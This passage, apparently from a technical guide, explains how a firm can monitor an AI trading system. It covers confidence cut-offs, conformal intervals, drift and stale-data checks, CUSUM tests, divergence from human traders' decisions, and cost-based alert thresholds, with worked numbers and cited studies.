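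Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested confidence cut-offs on the Nasdaq headlines. They tried 18 combinations of model, method of measuring confidence, and headlines with or without company names, and set a cut-off for each using the 2021 data. None gave a statistically reliable improvement in accuracy in 2022 and 2023. Asking a model the same question five times didn't help either, because the five answers were identical in 96% to 98% of cases. The models had 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger or newer ones might do better. Predicting the next day's return from headlines is also especially hard.

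Another problem with referral in trading is that it only helps if the overseer does better than the model on the cases referred. A doctor may well recognize a scan that a model classifies with low confidence, but few traders can say whether a stock will rise in the next ten minutes when the model puts the probability at 52%. Skipping the trade is usually the better response to a single weak forecast, and it requires no attention from the overseer.

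The overseer can do more with a change in the overall pattern. If the system normally skips 40% of its forecasts and has skipped 75% since ten o'clock, something about the market or the data has probably changed. One alert on that share is worth more than hundreds of alerts on individual forecasts. (Where to put the cut-off depends on the costs of errors and of attention, which a later section calculates.)

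### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for building intervals that contain the result at a chosen rate. It works with any model, since it uses only the model's past errors. The simplest version, for a 95% interval, takes four steps:

1. Train the model on older data and set aside the latest 60 results.
2. Forecast each of those 60 results and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 58th. (The rule is 95% of 61, rounded up, where 61 counts the 60 old errors and the new one.)
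4. Add that error to the new forecast and subtract it. If the 58th error is 2.1 percentage points and the new forecast is +0.3%, the interval runs from −1.8% to +2.4%.

If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking, it has a 58 in 61 chance, or 95.1%, of being no larger than the 58th-smallest old error. This guarantee doesn't require returns to follow a bell curve or the model to be accurate, because an inaccurate model gets wide intervals.

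The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order of the observations carries no information. Market returns violate it because large moves tend to follow large moves. If the 60 stored errors come from a quiet spring and a crisis starts today, the new error has a much greater than 1-in-61 chance of being the largest. The interval is then too narrow during the crisis, when the overseer needs it most.

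Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, measured the effect with a version that widens a model's own upper and lower limits and recalculates the adjustment from the latest 60 observations. Over 1,448 forecasts from 2019 to 2025, its 95% intervals contained 95.23% of the S&P 500's returns. From February to April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, they contained only 80.00%, so returns fell outside them four times as often as intended. A standard volatility model's intervals contained 94.55% in the same months. For gold, however, the conformal intervals did better, with 87.27% against 70.91%, so the study does not favor one method in every crisis.

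Some newer methods widen the intervals whenever too many results fall outside them. This restores average coverage over the long run, but as *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) observes, they adapt only after the failures happen.

Alerts can use the number of results that fall outside a 95% interval, which should be about 3 in every 60. If the results were independent, eight or more would fall outside by chance in only about 1% of sets of 60 results, so eight is a reasonable count at which to tell the overseer that the model's estimate of the normal range is out of date. Clustered returns will trigger the alert more often, which is partly what the firm wants here.

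### Confident and wrong

Low confidence is a poor trigger by itself, because some of the worst errors come with high confidence. Suppose a simple model has learned that a stock rises 60% of the time on the day after a 3% fall, and its training data contain no larger fall. If it uses a logistic formula, a common way to turn inputs into probabilities, and gives a 50% chance of a rise when the price has not moved, it will give about 84% after a 12% fall. That higher figure comes from extending the curve beyond the training data, and no data support it. A model built from decision trees would treat a 12% fall like the largest fall in its training data, so its confidence wouldn't drop either.

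A firm can check whether a model's inputs resemble its training data by counting how many fall outside the 1st to 99th percentile range of that data. With 40 inputs, it should expect an average of 0.8 outside that range on an ordinary day, so an alert set at one would fire often. An alert set at five or six would be more informative, although inputs that move together can still cross their limits at the same time.

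The harder case is when the inputs look normal but their meaning has changed. For example, investors may start to sell after good earnings reports, which used to make shares rise. A fixed model calculates its confidence from the inputs, so if the reports look the same as before, its confidence that shares will rise will still be, say, 70%. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves more generally that if the pattern of inputs stays exactly the same, no summary of the model's uncertainty scores can detect the change better than a coin toss.

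Sanderink also tested the idea on a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks between 2016 and early 2025. A second model estimated how wrong each stock's rank was likely to be, and it had some success with individual stocks. Sanderink averaged these estimates across all stocks to see whether the average would reveal the days on which the whole ranking failed. Over 1,865 trading days, the average uncertainty was higher on a randomly chosen bad day than on a randomly chosen good one about 55% of the time. A useless signal would score 50% and a perfect one 100%.

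An experiment with photographs separates the two kinds of change more cleanly. When Sanderink corrupted the pictures, visibly changing the inputs, average uncertainty scored 95.5% at identifying the bad batches. It scored exactly 50% when only the correct labels changed. Real markets mix the two kinds of change, so average uncertainty will sometimes work. It scored 75% on the stocks in the first months of 2024, when the inputs were also shifting, but that result covers only 84 days.

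The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports a similar problem in trading systems built on language models, whose confidence can stay high while their decisions lose money. An alert triggered by falling confidence may therefore be long delayed in such a system.

### Combining confidence with what is at stake

Low confidence also triggers alerts that don't matter. If the model's confidence in a €5,000 trade is 52%, the overseer has no reason to look at it.

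Evidence from a medical system suggests that a model's confidence and a case's need for review are separate things. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a team of language-model agents that act as nurses, doctors and specialists. Each agent assesses a case, rates its risk, states a confidence between 0 and 1, and recommends whether to escalate the case, which can eventually reach a human clinician. The researchers expected low confidence when agents recommended escalation, but the agents were more confident than in other cases. When agents recommended escalation with more than 90% confidence, they had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk.

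The agents were stating confidence in their own assessment, which helps explain the result. An agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger should ask for a doctor, but a rule based only on low confidence would have left the case with the agent.

The evidence is limited because the language models' confidence is self-reported and the paper shows the difference in a chart without giving its size. A small panel of doctors rated how necessary human review was in 20 cases and agreed moderately well, but their ratings don't confirm that the system asked for review at the right times. Although no one has shown that the pattern holds in trading, the underlying point carries over easily, because how serious a mistake would be is a separate question from how likely it is.

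A firm can combine the two by estimating the expected loss from being wrong:

expected loss = chance of being wrong × value of the trade × typical move against it

With a typical adverse move of 2%, the €5,000 trade at 52% confidence has an expected loss of 0.48 × €5,000 × 2%, or €48. For a €5 million trade at 85%, the expected loss is €15,000, so it deserves far more attention even though the model is much more confident about it. If the model is the one in the calibration table, its 85% forecasts are right only 60% of the time, and the expected loss is actually €40,000. Overconfidence therefore moves the largest trades down the overseer's list.

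It seems safer to let model confidence tighten a size limit but never loosen it. A firm with a soft block at €2 million per parent order could lower it to €1 million when confidence is in the lowest tenth of the model's recent forecasts, or when several inputs are outside their training range. A confidence of 97% should not raise the limit to €3 million, because the soft block is meant to catch confident errors on large orders.

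### Drift in the inputs and stale data

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to results. Firms can detect the first kind immediately, without waiting to see whether the forecasts were right. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The firm divides an input's training values into bins, compares the share of values in each bin then and now, and adds up the following across the bins:

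(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

If four bins each held 25% of the training data and now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the PSI is about 0.23. Sanderink's specification calls for a review of the model above 0.20 and a reduction in risk above 0.50. The study did not test these design thresholds in live trading. The specification uses the largest PSI among the inputs, so a model with more inputs will produce more false alarms.

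Input drift and forecast failure can each occur without the other. In Sanderink's test, a combined drift measure predicted whether the model's recent accuracy would be poor ten trading days later with a score of 64%, where 50% is chance. Its main component, drift in the model's features, scored 65.5% in the years used to develop the system but only 54.3% in the later period held back for testing. Disagreement between two separately trained models scored 49.7%, so it was useless as a warning. A drift alert is a good reason to examine the model during the day, but this evidence does not justify waking anyone up for one.

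Stale data needs a stronger response, because it is a fault rather than a matter of degree. If a price feed freezes, the system keeps receiving the last price, and the stock appears to have stopped moving. A model that treats low volatility as a sign of safety may then become more confident and trade more. Alerts on falling confidence will miss this, so the firm has to measure the age of the data.

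The system should record both when the source published each item and when the firm received it. *FinAbstain* (2026) uses an item in a forecast only if both times are earlier than the forecast, which also prevents a backtest from using news that the system could not yet have seen. In live trading, a long gap between the two times indicates a slow connection, and a long wait since the last item indicates a dead one. A small stock may go ten minutes without a trade, so the limit should depend on how often each instrument normally updates. For a heavily traded share, a few seconds without an update while the rest of the market moves is enough to block new orders and alert the overseer.

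### Detecting a decline in accuracy

Inputs can look normal even after their relationship to what the model predicts has changed, and only the model's results can reveal this. But results are noisy. Suppose a model's hit rate falls from 55% to 50%, which is enough to turn a profitable strategy into one that incurs trading costs and earns nothing. The hit rate over the last 100 forecasts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a model that still works can easily show a hit rate of 50%.

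A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, copes better because it lets small pieces of evidence build up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + error(t) − normal error − allowance)

The firm raises an alert when the running total, S, exceeds a threshold, h. The term error(t) is 1 if a forecast was wrong and 0 if it was right, and its normal average is 0.45. The allowance keeps S from climbing while the model is working. The usual choice is half the change the firm wants to detect, so the allowance is 0.025 for a rise in average error from 0.45 to 0.50. Each wrong forecast then adds 0.525 to S and each right one subtracts 0.475, but S never falls below zero. Starting from zero, two wrong forecasts raise S to 1.05, and three right ones bring it back to zero. S tends to fall by 0.025 per forecast at a hit rate of 55% and to rise by the same amount at 50%.

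The choice of h trades speed against false alarms. The following averages are approximate, assume independent forecasts, and start from S = 0:

| h | Forecasts needed to detect the fall to 50% | Forecasts between false alarms at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 430 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 620 | 11,000 |

With 20 scored forecasts a day and h set at 15, the firm would detect the fall after about 21 trading days (a month) and have a false alarm every 180 trading days (roughly nine months). With only one forecast a day, detection would take 430 trading days, more than a year and a half. No setting of h avoids this delay, because a fall of five points is small compared with the luck in each forecast. A strategy that makes few forecasts can therefore lose its edge long before the firm can prove it.

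Twenty forecasts on the same day are rarely independent. If the whole market reverses, most of them will be wrong at once, S will jump, and false alarms will be more frequent than in the table. The firm can instead give the CUSUM one figure a day, the share of that day's forecasts that were wrong, and choose h by running the rule on recorded trading to see when it would have fired.

Sanderink's model predicted returns over 20 trading days, so each forecast's official score was available only after those 20 days. To detect declines in accuracy sooner, Sanderink scored each forecast on its first five days of returns and ran a CUSUM on those early scores. Of 21 declines that were not preceded by unusual drift in the model's inputs, the CUSUM detected 10, while an average of the official scores detected 5 at the same allowed rate of false alarms. When both methods detected a decline, the CUSUM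 typically did so 25 trading days earlier. However, the CUSUM missed more than half of the declines, and the results come from a backtest on one group of stocks, using settings fitted to the same years.

The best response to such an alert is probably to investigate or trade smaller amounts, rather than stop trading automatically. Sanderink tested an automatic stop that relied mainly on recent accuracy and kept the strategy out of the market on 47% of days. The reported rates imply that the ranking was working on about half of those days. The stop lowered the strategy's Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) from 2.73 to 1.93 and left its largest loss during the 2024 crisis period unchanged at 7.4%.

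## Alerts on divergence from human trades

Detecting a decline in accuracy can take a month or more, but a firm can compare the AI's decisions with human traders' decisions much sooner. If the AI and the trading desk normally agree and then stop agreeing, something has changed in the AI, the market or the traders.

### Choosing a human benchmark

The cleanest comparison is with traders who decide on the same cases at the same time, using the same information. This is easy in shadow mode, where the AI runs on live data and the firm records its trades without sending them to the market, while the traders work as usual. Once the AI goes live, the traders' decisions become hypothetical. They have to write them down before seeing the AI's choice, because otherwise many will just go along with it. Nobody can do this for thousands of decisions a day, so the firm needs a sample of perhaps 20. The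 sample should be random, because traders choosing their own cases would probably pick the AI's strangest trades, making agreement look lower than it is.

*TrustTrade* (Li, Gonsalves et al., 2026) collected this kind of record from 19 students and faculty members at Harvard. A simulation revealed information about a stock in stages, and at each stage the participants entered an action, a confidence rating and a reason. Their early choices mostly matched their final ones, whereas trading agents built on language models often changed direction at the last stage. A firm should therefore compare final decisions, or it will count early choices that were never traded. Hypothetical decisions can still mislead, since a trader with nothing at stake may take more risk than one who will have to explain a loss.

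If traders have no time for this, the firm can look up what they did in similar past conditions. For each decision by the AI, software finds, say, the 50 past cases with the closest volatility, time of day and existing position, and counts how often the desk bought, sold or did nothing. This requires an archive that includes the times when traders chose not to trade, which order records leave out. The method also works badly in new conditions, when an alert would be most useful, because even the 50 closest cases may not be similar. The software should measure how close they are and make no comparison if they are too different.

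The firm can also train a model to imitate its traders, using records of market conditions and what the traders did in them. This is called behavioral cloning, and it gives an instant comparison for every decision. *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2021), by researchers at J.P. Morgan, notes that financial institutions already store plenty of suitable data. *Automated Creation of a High-Performing Algorithmic Trader via Deep Learning* (2020) describes a model trained on other trading algorithms instead, because professional traders are busy and expensive, and the researchers expected regulatory and internal obstacles to recording enough of their decisions. Both views can be right, because stored orders probably don't include what the trader was looking at.

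Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, give some idea of how closely a model can follow people. They trained models on the past holdings of 1,706 actively managed US equity funds between 1990 and 2023 to predict whether each fund would buy, sell or hold each stock in the next quarter. (A change of less than 1% counted as holding.) On average, 71% of the predictions were right, compared with 52% for always predicting the manager's most common action. Trading desks make much faster decisions, however. Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, also points out that predicting direction is only a first step towards predicting how much a manager will trade and when. His slides raise the possibility that decisions not to trade account for much of the accuracy.

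Errors in the imitation model carry over into the alert. If the AI agrees with the imitation model 80% of the time, and the imitation model matches the desk 71% of the time, the AI's true agreement with the desk could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The firm therefore needs to keep testing the imitation model against the desk's real decisions.

The easiest benchmark to obtain is the log of human overrides, which records each time someone cancelled or changed the AI's order. But some orders may have escaped an override only because nobody reviewed them. If the overseer reviews 50 of the day's 2,000 decisions and overrides 10, the override rate is 0.5% of all decisions but 20% of those reviewed. Even the 20% probably overstates how often the overseer would disagree with the AI overall if alerts led the overseer to those 50.

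*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites research that found people's willingness to accept an algorithm's recommendation depends largely on how confident they are in their own decisions. A rise in overrides may therefore mean only that a more confident trader has joined the desk.

### Measures of divergence

The simplest measure is the share of matched decisions on which the AI and the trader choose different directions. The result depends on how the firm matches decisions. If the AI buys at 10:00 and the trader buys at 10:20, they disagree under a 15-minute matching window but agree under a 30-minute one.

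It also depends on how the firm counts decisions to do nothing. Suppose the AI and the trader each hold 80% of the time, buy 10% and sell 10%. They would agree on 66% of decisions by pure chance (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), so an agreement rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.14 ÷ 0.34, or 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

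When the AI and the trader agree on direction, the firm can measure the difference in size as ln(AI's quantity ÷ trader's quantity). Twice the trader's size and half the trader's size are then equally far from zero, at 0.69 and −0.69. The difference in timing is the AI's trade time minus the trader's. For both measures, the firm should look at the typical distance from zero as well as the average. An AI that trades twice the trader's size half the time and half the trader's size the rest of the time averages zero on the size measure, even though it never matches the trader's size.

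If the firm can't match individual decisions, it can compare how often the AI and the desk take each action. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(AI ‖ desk) = sum over all actions of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of the AI's decisions that take a given action, and q is the same share for the desk. For each action, the firm divides the AI's share by the desk's and takes the logarithm, then averages the results, weighted by the AI's shares. The result is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

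| Action | Desk (q) | AI (p) | p × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 30% | 50% | 0.255 |
| Hold | 50% | 40% | −0.089 |
| Sell | 20% | 10% | −0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.097 |

Even if the AI's habits matched the desk's exactly, a sample of 100 independent decisions would give a divergence of about 0.01 on average, so 0.097 is well above what luck would normally produce. An action that the desk has never taken makes the divergence infinite, so the firm should add a small count to every action first. Swapping the AI and the desk generally gives a different number. (Adding the two versions together gives the population stability index from the previous section.)

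KL divergence compares how often the desk and the AI take each action, so it can miss disagreements on individual trades. If the desk buys as often as it sells, and the AI does the opposite on every trade, the divergence is zero. KL divergence can reveal a change in style, such as a sudden preference for buying, but it is a poor substitute for comparing the AI's and the desk's decisions on the same trades.

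### When agreement falls from 80% to 65%

Suppose the AI normally agrees with the desk on direction in 80% of matched decisions, but agreed in only 65 of the latest 100. If the decisions are independent, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Agreement has fallen by 15 points, or 3.75 standard errors. Luck alone would produce 65 or fewer agreements about once in 3,000 sets of 100 decisions, so an alert looks well justified. (This treats the normal rate of 80% as known. If the firm estimated it from 400 earlier decisions, the fall is about 3.4 standard errors.)

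However, trading decisions often aren't independent. If the AI lowers its outlook for banks and the desk doesn't, that single difference may produce disagreements on 15 bank stocks in one morning. One parent order can show up as dozens of child orders. If the AI holds a position that the desk would have sold, an hourly comparison counts the same disagreement every hour.

Suppose the 100 decisions came from ten days with ten decisions each, and the correlation between decisions on the same day is 0.3. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the standard error rises from 4 points to 7.7 and the same fall is just under two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall this large in about one set in 40. A firm that checks every two weeks would therefore get a false alarm about every year and a half, rather than less than once a century as in the first calculation.

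The firm can avoid guessing the correlation by counting each parent order once, calculating one agreement rate per day, and measuring how much the daily rates normally vary. A CUSUM on those daily rates would also catch a slower decline.

### Traders who disagree with each other

An AI can't agree with every trader if the traders don't agree among themselves. Suppose the desk has a house view on whether to buy or sell each stock, and each trader follows it 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two traders then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of decisions. An AI that always followed the house view would agree with any one trader on 85% of decisions. An agreement rate of 80% would be higher than the rate between two traders, and a target of 95% would be out of reach. Comparing the AI with the majority of three traders raises the limit to about 94%, but requires three times as many human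 decisions.

The firm can measure agreement between traders by giving two of them some of the same cases. It must also track whose decisions it compares with the AI's. Suppose the AI agrees with Anna 85% of the time and with Ben 60%. If Anna supplies 80% of the decisions and Ben 20%, overall agreement is 80%. If Anna goes on holiday and the proportions reverse, overall agreement drops to 65%. That change in proportions would account for the entire fall in the example above, without any change in the AI.

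Using other AI systems as the benchmark would have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that language-model agents often made different decisions in identical market conditions.

### Why divergence can be good or bad

Comparing the AI's trades with human trades can reveal a fault that no limit catches. Suppose a software update reverses the sign of the model's final signal, so that it sells the stocks it should buy. Its order sizes, inputs and confidence scores all look normal. But if the AI and the human traders used to agree on 80% of buy-or-sell decisions, they now agree on 20%. After ten independent decisions, the firm would expect to see two agreements instead of eight. A working model would have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing two or fewer times. A loss alert would probably take much longer to trigger, because returns on individual trades are so noisy.

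On the other hand, a firm that wanted the same trades as before would have less reason to use an AI. The AI's profit may come from trades the desk would not have made. Cohen and colleagues found that the fund managers whose trades were hardest to predict outperformed their peers, while the most predictable managers underperformed. The gap reached 0.79% over four quarters. This evidence is indirect, since it compares managers with a model of their own habits. Reuter also doubts that unpredictable trades necessarily reflect skill or effort. For example, funds with volatile flows of investors' money may have both more predictable trades and lower returns.

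Some human habits are also worth avoiding, such as the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning positions too early and keep losing ones too long. *Human vs. Machine*, a comparison of human traders and algorithms, finds that this effect worsens the human traders' already poor performance. An AI without the habit will often sell losing positions that the desk would keep, and an alert on each of these sales would encourage the overseer to cancel sales that the firm should make.

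For the same reason, a high agreement rate doesn't prove that the AI is working well. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) placed fourteen frontier models in a simulated market and found that they also showed the disposition effect and expected recent price trends to continue. An AI that shares the desk's habits will agree with the desk even when both are wrong.

Alerting on every difference would also take up a lot of the overseer's time. At 80% agreement, 200 decisions a day would produce 40 alerts. If the overseer settled most of them in the desk's favor, the firm would end up with roughly the desk's own trades while also paying for the AI. Making an AI trade more like people may reduce both risk and return. In a study by Li and colleagues, when two models were allowed to invest only part of their money, their largest fall from a peak shrank from 12.1% to 5.0%, closer to the human participants'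 cautious style, but their return also fell from 29.6% to 12.5%. These figures cover three stocks over one quarter. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much risk the firm wants to take, which can't be determined by comparing the AI with human traders.

### How well people override models

A disagreement is worth acting on only if people are reasonably good at judging when to override the model. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of research from outside trading, concludes that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm are typically wrong. In several US jurisdictions, for instance, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. But the review also cites a case in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors.

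There is less evidence from trading, and some of it is more favorable. Quantpedia's *Combining Discretionary and Algorithmic Trading* describes an experiment in which Zarattini and Stamatoudis (2024) asked an experienced trader to decide which stocks an algorithm should buy after a sharp overnight rise. They used 9,794 such gaps from 2016 to 2023 and hid identifying details on the charts so that the trader could not rely on hindsight. The trader accepted about 18% of the cases, and this selection made an unprofitable rule profitable. Agreement this low would set off almost any divergence alert, but in this experiment the trader's judgment was worth following. However, this was a simulation with a single skilled trader, so it is weak evidence about traders in general.

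For *Humans in charge of trading robots* (2024), Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues ran 17 experimental markets with students, who could use simple trading robots in 13 of them. Robot users did not earn more on average, but those who also did a substantial amount of trading by hand did. This doesn't prove that manual trading raised their earnings. The researchers suggest that people who are good at choosing when to use a robot may also be good at trading by hand.

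The experiment also shows why a firm should be careful about treating overrides as evidence of a fault. In sessions where students could stop their robots, they started about 11 per trading period and stopped about 9. The number of robots started in the previous period strongly predicted how many they stopped, while mispricing predicted it only weakly.

People can add the most when they have information that the model lacks. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) draws this lesson from a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in which merchants at an auto parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. It recommends adding people's private information to the algorithm's decisions, for example by letting buyers choose which products to stock while the algorithm allocates the inventory. A trading firm could start by requiring a reason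 for every override. "The company announced a merger an hour ago, and the model has no news data" is much more useful than "The price looks too high", because the firm can check it and perhaps add the missing information to the model's inputs.

*Human-AI Synergy in Statistical Arbitrage* (*Risks*, 2026) proposes a more formal arrangement for statistical arbitrage, a bet that prices that normally move together will return to their usual relationship after drifting apart. The AI would generate the trading signals, while people would set the risk limits and review high-risk signals to which the model assigns high confidence. The firm would then add the human corrections to the model's training data.

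The paper builds a conceptual framework from a review of 52 studies, but it doesn't test the framework and has no data on overrides. Its case for reviewing signals by hand relies partly on research into fintech lending. It therefore offers ideas for organizing human review but doesn't show that such review makes statistical arbitrage safer or more profitable.

Training on human corrections would also make divergence alerts less informative. A model that learns from overrides will tend to agree with the desk more often, whether or not the overrides were right. According to the paper, the process should help only when the corrections reflect sound judgment. The firm should probably wait to see how each override turned out before training on it, and keep a random sample of human decisions out of the training data for later comparison.

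### Telling a fault from an advantage

Later results are the best test of whether the AI or the trader was right. For each disagreement, the firm can record what each choice earned or would have earned, after costs, and average the differences. It should include trades that the overseer cancelled, because otherwise it won't learn which cancellations were mistakes. Detecting a small advantage takes many cases. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2% per trade and the AI's true advantage is 0.1%, the firm needs about 1,600 independent disagreements before it can expect the measured advantage to reach two standard errors. At 20 disagreements a day, that takes 80 trading days, or nearly four months.

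Until then, the firm should look first at disagreements about large trades, as it does with low-confidence trades. If most of the disagreements are about large trades, an AI may agree with the desk on 80% of trades by number but only 50% by value. Disagreements about small trades can wait for a weekly review.

A sudden change in how often the AI agrees with the desk is more suspicious than a large but steady difference. If an AI has agreed with the desk 60% of the time since shadow mode and has made money, it is probably just following its strategy. A drop in agreement from 80% to 65% in a week needs an explanation, and the pattern of the new disagreements helps to find it.

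| Pattern of new disagreements | Likely explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Many instruments, starting at the same moment | Software change or data fault | Model version and data feeds |
| Mostly one trader's decisions | New roster, or a trader who has changed approach | Agreement with each trader separately |
| One sector, always in the same direction | A single difference of opinion | Total exposure to the sector and the trader's reasons |
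| Many instruments, growing over weeks | Drift, or a retrained model | Changes in the inputs and recent results |

The overseer can check the model version and the roster in minutes. If neither explains the fall, the firm can reduce the AI's size limits while it investigates, as it would after a decline in accuracy.

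## Calculating a threshold from costs, base rates and available attention

A trigger can measure the right thing and still produce more alerts than the overseer can review. Harmful decisions are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, so the firm has to account for the base rate, the cost of a review and the overseer's time when it sets thresholds.

### Why most alerts are false

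Suppose a trading AI makes 50,000 decisions a day and 5 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector catches 90% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day the overseer gets 4.5 real alerts and about 500 false ones. The general formula is

precision = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of harmful decisions the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones it flags. Here precision is about 0.9%, so the overseer examines 112 alerts for each harmful decision found.

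*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when intrusions into a computer system are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Its example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions. If detection software caught both and flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of its alarms would be real. At the lower false alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them would reduce the share of real alarms only from two-thirds to 58%.

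The trading example behaves the same way.

| Detector | False alarms per day | Real alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| Catches every harmful decision | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless decisions | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless decisions | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |

Measured precision can be even lower. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were true attacks, 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were activity that matched the rule but had a legitimate business reason. Precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and about 27% if failed attempts count too. A trading firm likewise needs to decide what counts as a real alert before it calculates a threshold, for instance whether to include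 a mistaken order that a hard block would have stopped.

### The cost rule

A precision of 0.9% sounds useless, but it may be good enough if a review is cheap and the loss is large. Let p be the probability that a decision is harmful, L the loss the firm could avoid, r the chance that the overseer prevents it, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the firm pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. The review is worthwhile when

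p × r × L > c, or p > c ÷ (r × L).

With c = $50, L = $100,000 and r = 0.8, the threshold is 50 ÷ 80,000 = 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600. (The next section discusses who should choose these figures.) The detector's alerts have an average probability of 0.9%, well above the threshold. Few firms make five $100,000 mistakes a day, but even with L at $10,000 the threshold would be 0.625%, still below the alerts' average. At that lower L, reviewing all 504 alerts would cost about $25,000 a day and save about $36,000.

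The table shows the threshold for other values of L and r, with c still at $50.

| Avoidable loss | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.31% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.063% | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| $500,000 | 0.013% | 0.025% | 0.1% |

Other fields use versions of the same rule. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the example of a bank transfer that is worth stopping at a 10% probability of fraud, because the expected loss exceeds the handling cost of about €10. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) includes a term equivalent to r, called mitigation effectiveness. It often falls with time. For example, a bank that blocks a cloned card after several payments can save only the money not yet spent. A trading alert similarly loses value as the system's orders fill.

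Some published formulas leave r out. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on security alerts, divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.05%, which is right only if every real alert leads to a rescue.

### When a review interrupts a good trade

The calculation above assumes that trading continues while the overseer looks. A soft block holds the order, so a false alarm also costs the firm whatever the delay does to a good trade. Teinemaa and colleagues' model has a separate term for needless interventions. If that cost is k, the review is worthwhile when

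p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × k.

With k = $200, the threshold rises from 0.0625% to 0.31%. A firm could therefore justify sending an alert without interrupting the order at a probability where a soft block would cost more than it saves.

The cost of delay usually grows with the size of the trade. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) addresses a similar problem at Amazon, which must decide which customer orders to investigate for fraud. Multiplying price by probability of fraud would send nearly every expensive order to the investigators and delay honest customers. The paper's formula also counts the cost of investigating, the customer's annoyance and the lost profit margin. Suppose the margin is 10%, a fraudulent order loses the other 90% of its price, an investigation costs $5 and annoyance costs $10. (The last two figures are invented.) The threshold is then 33% for a $50 order and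 13% for a $500 order, but it never falls below 10%, however expensive the order. If a trading firm holds large orders for review, its threshold should level off too.

A firm can easily count the same money twice in these calculations. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline, such as the firm's position before the decision. If a good trade earns $200 and cancelling it earns nothing, cancelling it by mistake costs $200. If the firm instead records the completed trade as a $200 gain and the cancelled one as a $200 loss, the mistake appears to cost $400.

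Overseers also cancel good trades by mistake, and k should include this. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation in which an environmental AI system was right 92.7% of the time without review. Referring some cases to a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, but a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Few traders can judge price forecasts that well, so review is more worthwhile for faults that an overseer can verify, such as a wrong quantity or a frozen price.

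### Uncertainty about the loss and the probability

L should be the average loss, which can be far from the typical loss. Suppose nine out of ten harmful decisions cost $20,000 each and the tenth costs $820,000. The average is $100,000, so the threshold stays at 0.0625%. A firm that used the typical $20,000 would set the threshold at 0.31%, five times too high, and would ignore many alerts worth examining.

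The chance of preventing a loss may also depend on its size. If the overseer stops 90% of the small losses but only 30% of the large ones, which tend to develop faster, the average saving per harmful decision is

0.9 × 0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × 0.3 × $820,000 = $40,800

instead of $80,000, and the threshold is 0.12%. Multiplying the average r by the average L would hide this.

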